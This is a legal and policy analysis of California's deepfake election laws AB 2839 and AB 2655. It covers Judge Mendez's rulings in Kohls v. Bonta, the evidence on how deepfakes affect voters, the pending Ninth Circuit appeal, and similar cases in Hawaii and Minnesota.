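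California's June 2026 primary was a rough test of how an election would go without the laws, because Mendez had ruled against both by then. An AI-made image of a blue-haired "California voter" stuffing a ballot box, with the logo of Google's AI tool still in the corner, circulated on several social networks from 5 June. The fact-checking site PolitiFact debunked it three days later in *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026). But the most widespread fraud theory, which a deepfake law would not have addressed, grew out of a mix-up over vote counts, according to the Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). A delay in the Associated Press's data had briefly made it look as if Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had won none of 24,000 newly counted votes. *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero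 votes* (McCullough, 2026) explained that he had in fact gained 21,870 in an election-night update.

A case from October 2026 was closer to what legislators had in mind. Nithya Raman's campaign in Los Angeles filed ethics complaints against a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money, over an AI voice that impersonated her. *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* (Seedorff, 2026) reported this eight days before the vote. The complaints are evidence that somebody made a fake, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

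Experiments provide better evidence about deception. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented political scandal as video, audio or text. Nearly half of a representative sample believed the deepfake video, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing. So deepfakes can deceive voters, but the result counts against a law that restricts deepfakes and not false headlines.

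The evidence that deepfakes affect votes is weaker. The state cited research that deepfakes can affect whether people vote and what they think of candidates, but did not say how large either effect is. EPIC cited *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017), in which the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated that fake election stories received as many as 760 million visits. That figure measures exposure to written stories, not the effect of deepfakes on votes. Allcott and Gentzkow also estimated that if one fake story was about as persuasive as one television advertisement, all the stories in their database would have changed vote shares by only hundredths of a percentage point.

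A shift that small could still decide a close council race, and probably no one would detect it. Supporters of the laws can fairly argue that a legislature should not have to wait for a stolen election before it acts. But under strict scrutiny the state has to show that the harm is real, and it had little evidence of an effect on votes. Masnick's "overhyped" is a reasonable description of the record so far, although he was too quick to conclude that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem".

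### Real footage dismissed as fake

Masnick thinks the reverse problem is more common. He wrote on Techdirt that the "biggest thing" with deepfakes tends to be people who blame a deepfake, "usually unsuccessfully", after really being caught on video behaving badly. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Trump tried something similar when he falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport. Many other people had photographed the same crowd.

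Masnick linked to *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, then saw a politician dismiss the story as false. The denial won back some support when the report was in writing but mostly failed when it was on video. This backs up Masnick's "usually unsuccessfully" but not his claim about what is most common, because the researchers did not count how often politicians make such denials.

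Both California laws dealt with altered media, so neither covered a politician who calls a real video fake. Supporters can answer that such a denial is believable only because convincing fakes exist. A related finding in Pellerin's bill, AB 2839, was that voters "will not know what images, audio, or video they can trust". But a law would have to make fakes much rarer in general to restore that trust, and AB 2839 prohibited only certain fakes, for part of the year, in one state.

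## What the courts decided on each disputed point

Every ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* so far comes from one judge, Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

- On 2 October 2024 he blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).
- On 5 August 2025 he ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempts AB 2655. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) followed on 20 August and bars the state from enforcing that law against X Corp. and Rumble.
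- On 28 August he approved a deal between the state and the plaintiffs who post content, in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). The state promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.
- On 29 August he ruled against the whole of AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

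The last order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement of AB 2839 by Bonta and Weber. The 2024 injunction had no such limit. The likely reason for the change is *Trump v. CASA*, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal judges generally may not grant injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need. One district judge's ruling does not bind the others, so another satirist would have had to persuade a judge that Mendez was right.

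### Beyond defamation and fraud

The state had defended AB 2839 as a ban on the kind of lie that people can already sue over. In 2025, Mendez found that it went well beyond those existing claims. Defamation law deals with harm to someone's reputation. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and the harm could be to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which Mendez called amorphous. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered for it, and AB 2839 required neither.

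Mendez gave most weight to who could sue. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but under AB 2839 anyone who had received a fake could seek damages, even from someone who had merely reposted it. He thought this would invite malicious lawsuits and allow almost anyone "to act as a censorship czar".

This is a better answer to the state than the one Masnick gave in 2024, when he relied partly on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). He read that case as protecting even deliberate lies about the government. But under *Sullivan*, public officials can recover damages for knowing lies about themselves, and much of AB 2839 dealt with fakes of particular people. He did not repeat the *Sullivan* argument in 2025.

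As a fallback, the state argued from *Moody* that AB 2839 had too many lawful uses for a judge to strike down all of it. Mendez agreed that it had some lawful uses but held that the whole law was still invalid because it penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that help one. He called this viewpoint discrimination and cited *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks without first weighing the ban's lawful uses against its unlawful ones.

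That reasoning seems too broad, because defamation law also covers only statements that hurt someone, and courts don't treat it as viewpoint discrimination for that reason. Mendez added that the California law's unconstitutional uses would regularly outweigh its constitutional ones, but he did not try to measure either.

Mendez and Masnick agree on the basic point that exceptions to the First Amendment are narrow. Masnick had written in October 2024 that only a very narrow set of lies falls outside its protection, and Mendez, quoting the Supreme Court, called the exceptions "well-defined and narrowly limited".

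### Counterspeech and narrower laws

Mendez found that California has a compelling interest in protecting its elections, and he accepted the state's expert evidence that political deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they vote. His ruling therefore does not support Masnick's later view that the danger is overhyped. The state lost because it had not used the least restrictive means, which strict scrutiny also requires.

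In the 2025 order, Mendez listed several milder laws that California could have passed. The state could have punished only false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or let only candidates whom a fake had harmed sue. It could also have banned false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, which is where Masnick drew the line in September 2024. Mendez also pointed to existing defamation, privacy and copyright law, and to fact-checking and public education.

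The state replied that fakes spread faster than corrections. Mendez countered with testimony from the challengers' expert, who described X's Community Notes and Grok, an AI chatbot built into X, as "scalable solutions being adopted." Mendez concluded that the state had offered "no substantial evidence" that milder methods would not work.

This is a weak answer about speed, because a tool can handle many posts and still work too late. A Community Note appears only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful, which can take hours and often never happens. Grok had given users wrong ballot deadlines in the summer of 2024, and five secretaries of state wrote to Musk to complain. In his 2024 order, Mendez quoted Brandeis's phrase "if there be time", which EPIC later used against the challengers, but he did not ask whether there was time.

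Mendez's conclusion is stronger than his evidence for it because the state had the burden of proof. Under *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a government must show that milder methods would fail, not just that a ban is easier. Mendez saw no sign that California had tried any. He therefore did not have to find that corrections catch up with deepfakes, only that California had failed to prove they don't. A state that measured how long corrections take to reach voters in a small-town race could raise the argument again.

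The narrower laws on his list are also a stronger argument than Community Notes. A ban on only fake polling dates would restrict less speech than AB 2839 did, no matter how quickly corrections spread. It wouldn't help a mayor shown in a fake bribery video two days before the vote, but a lawsuit under AB 2839 might easily have come too late as well.

### What changed on parody labels

In 2024 Mendez objected mainly to the size of the label, which he thought would fail even the easier test the state wanted him to apply. But he wrote that labelling rules, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster".

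He also left in force the rule requiring a spoken notice in audio-only recordings. Neither side had discussed it, and he judged it reasonable on its face. Goldman, unlike Masnick, mentioned this exception when he wrote about the injunction.

In August 2025 Mendez struck down the audio rule with everything else, although the required notice had not become longer or more intrusive. In 2024 he had judged the rule by a standard for political disclosures that is easier to meet, but he now held that any label the state forces on satirists must pass strict scrutiny.

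The judge also looked more carefully at what each labelling rule would do without the rest of the law. The audio rule was part of the provision on candidates who make fakes of themselves, so by itself it would have required a candidate to label a harmless self-parody but required nothing of someone who faked an opponent. The state asked him to delete only the font-size rule and keep the parody label. He refused because jokes would then need a label while malicious fakes would not.

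This reasoning is sound, and it makes the 2024 exception look odd. The notice was a condition for exemption from a ban that Mendez had just blocked, so it is hard to see what the surviving rule required of anyone. Masnick's omission was a mistake, but it probably mattered little in practice.

It is still unclear whether a state may require any label on parody. Mendez wrote in 2025 that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", which would be true of a small one too. But that sentence ends a passage about oversized labels, and he later faulted California for not requiring labels on deceptive content in general. His reasoning may therefore allow a modest label on every convincing fake. California's 2026 rewrite addresses much of his first objection by reducing the required type size and exempting obvious jokes. If a court struck down the new ban but kept the label requirement, his later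 objection about unlabeled deceptive content would apply again.

### A law its own lawyers could not apply

Mendez did not need to decide in 2024 whether AB 2839 was too vague. In 2025 he held that it was, mainly because nobody can say in advance what is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. The video might please the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate depends on who watches it.

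At the hearing on 5 August 2025, Mendez asked about the Harris video that had started the case. The state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered it, although the state had had almost a year to consider the question. Mendez treated the lack of an answer as evidence that the law's scope was too uncertain.

That is a fair inference, though the lawyer may also have had tactical reasons. Answering yes would have meant admitting that the law restricts parody, while answering no would have been hard to reconcile with the state's argument in its 2024 brief that a voter who came across the video could have believed it was real.

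Mendez was not entirely consistent either. In one part of the 2025 order, he held that the videos by Kohls and The Babylon Bee would violate AB 2839 without the required label. A few pages later, he wrote that the Harris video could not "neatly be categorized" as inside or outside the law. In the first passage, he also shortened the statutory definition to content that would "falsely appear . . . authentic". The words he cut include "to a reasonable person", which the state relied on to exclude obvious jokes from the law.

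The vagueness ruling is more persuasive about harm than about deception, because courts routinely apply reasonable-person tests like the one for deception. Masnick had worried about judges deciding what is a joke, but Mendez had at least as much trouble with how to decide what hurts a campaign.

### Removal orders and Section 230

Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 and did not rule on the constitutional claims. He therefore has not decided whether the First Amendment allows a state to order platforms to remove deepfakes.

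Mendez read his reasons aloud in court, and X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) summarises them in detail. Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and somebody else supplied the material. Only the second condition was in dispute. Mendez held that taking down a post is a typical publisher's decision and that adding a label is much like editing. The duty to handle users' reports depended on the other two duties, so it failed too.

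He also accepted X Corp.'s claim about the reporting form, which had looked like the weakest part of its complaint. He reasoned that AB 2655 would let the state sue a platform whose reporting tool it found inadequate.

In explaining why the platforms needed an injunction, Mendez noted that at least 866 people counted as candidates under the law in the 2026 elections. He added that the law did not define "elected official", so the term might cover several hundred thousand people across the country. He agreed that platforms could not be expected to know what all of them had or hadn't said, and that they would remove too much content as a precaution.

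Masnick predicted in September 2024 that courts would throw out both laws, and Mendez did so within a year. The outcome also supported Masnick's remark that even a poorly argued case should win. Kohls got an injunction against AB 2839 fifteen days after suing, though Masnick thought his complaint was sloppy.

Masnick got the result right on AB 2655, but Judge Mendez did not rule on his main argument, that the law violated the First Amendment. Of the three arguments Masnick singled out in X Corp.'s complaint, Mendez ruled only on Section 230. Goldman came closer to the ruling in October 2024, when he wrote that Section 230 should preempt AB 2655 and that the law's limit to court orders, not damages, made no difference.

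### The appeal covers one law

Masnick also expected Bonta to appeal the 2024 injunction, but Bonta did not. The state appealed later in the case, on 19 September 2025, to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the challengers answered on 11 March.

The appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerns only AB 2655. The judgment against the original AB 2839 is not before the court, and the legislature has since rewritten that law. All three issues listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) are about AB 2655, and X Corp. quotes the state as agreeing that the dispute is "solely" about whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers. Accounts of the case can give the impression that both laws are at stake. On their page about *Kohls v. Bonta*,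 for example, Kohls's lawyers describe the appeal straight after the ruling on AB 2839. They also write that the district court "did not address" AB 2655, which is true only of the constitutional claims.

The state now argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no choice about removing a reported post that meets the definition. X Corp. answers that Section 230 forbids forcing a company to make a particular publishing decision, and that platforms would still have to judge whether each post met the definition. The state also argues that platforms need not monitor what users post, which is hard to reconcile with their duty to find and remove copies. Finally, the state argues that the law merely requires platforms to obey the law, but X Corp. points out that this is true of every statute.

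California's strongest argument may concern AB 2655's reporting requirement. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter*, decided four days before Mendez ruled, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a claim that Twitter had made child sexual abuse material too hard to report. But AB 2655 ties reporting to removal, so even this argument would be hard to win. X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. Kohls's lawyers list no hearing or decision on their case page.

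The courts may still decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that represents Rumble and The Babylon Bee, has asked the Ninth Circuit to rule against the law on that ground as well, and X Corp. has joined the request. If the Ninth Circuit instead overturns the judgment, the state's promise not to enforce the law lapses, and Mendez would probably have to consider the claims he put aside.

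### Hawaii and Minnesota

On 30 January 2026, in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a federal judge also ruled against a Hawaii law that, like AB 2839, restricted deceptive media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Alliance Defending Freedom cites the decision in arguing that California had less restrictive alternatives, and the reasoning on that point matches Mendez's.

Kohls has had less success in Minnesota, where he and Mary Franson, a state legislator, filed *Kohls v. Ellison* on 27 September 2024. Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the run-up to an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law, without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. She held that Franson had waited too long to sue and that Kohls lacked standing. She reasoned that the law did not threaten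 him because he labelled his videos as parody, so no reasonable viewer would take them for real.

In 2025 California also argued that the plaintiffs' parodies do not pass for authentic records and so fall outside its law, but Mendez rejected the argument. He noted that ordinary people had mistaken the videos for real and that the state had said in 2024 that a voter might do so. California had not disputed Kohls's standing when he asked for the 2024 injunction. Masnick thought Newsom had given up that objection with his post, and it succeeded in Minnesota.
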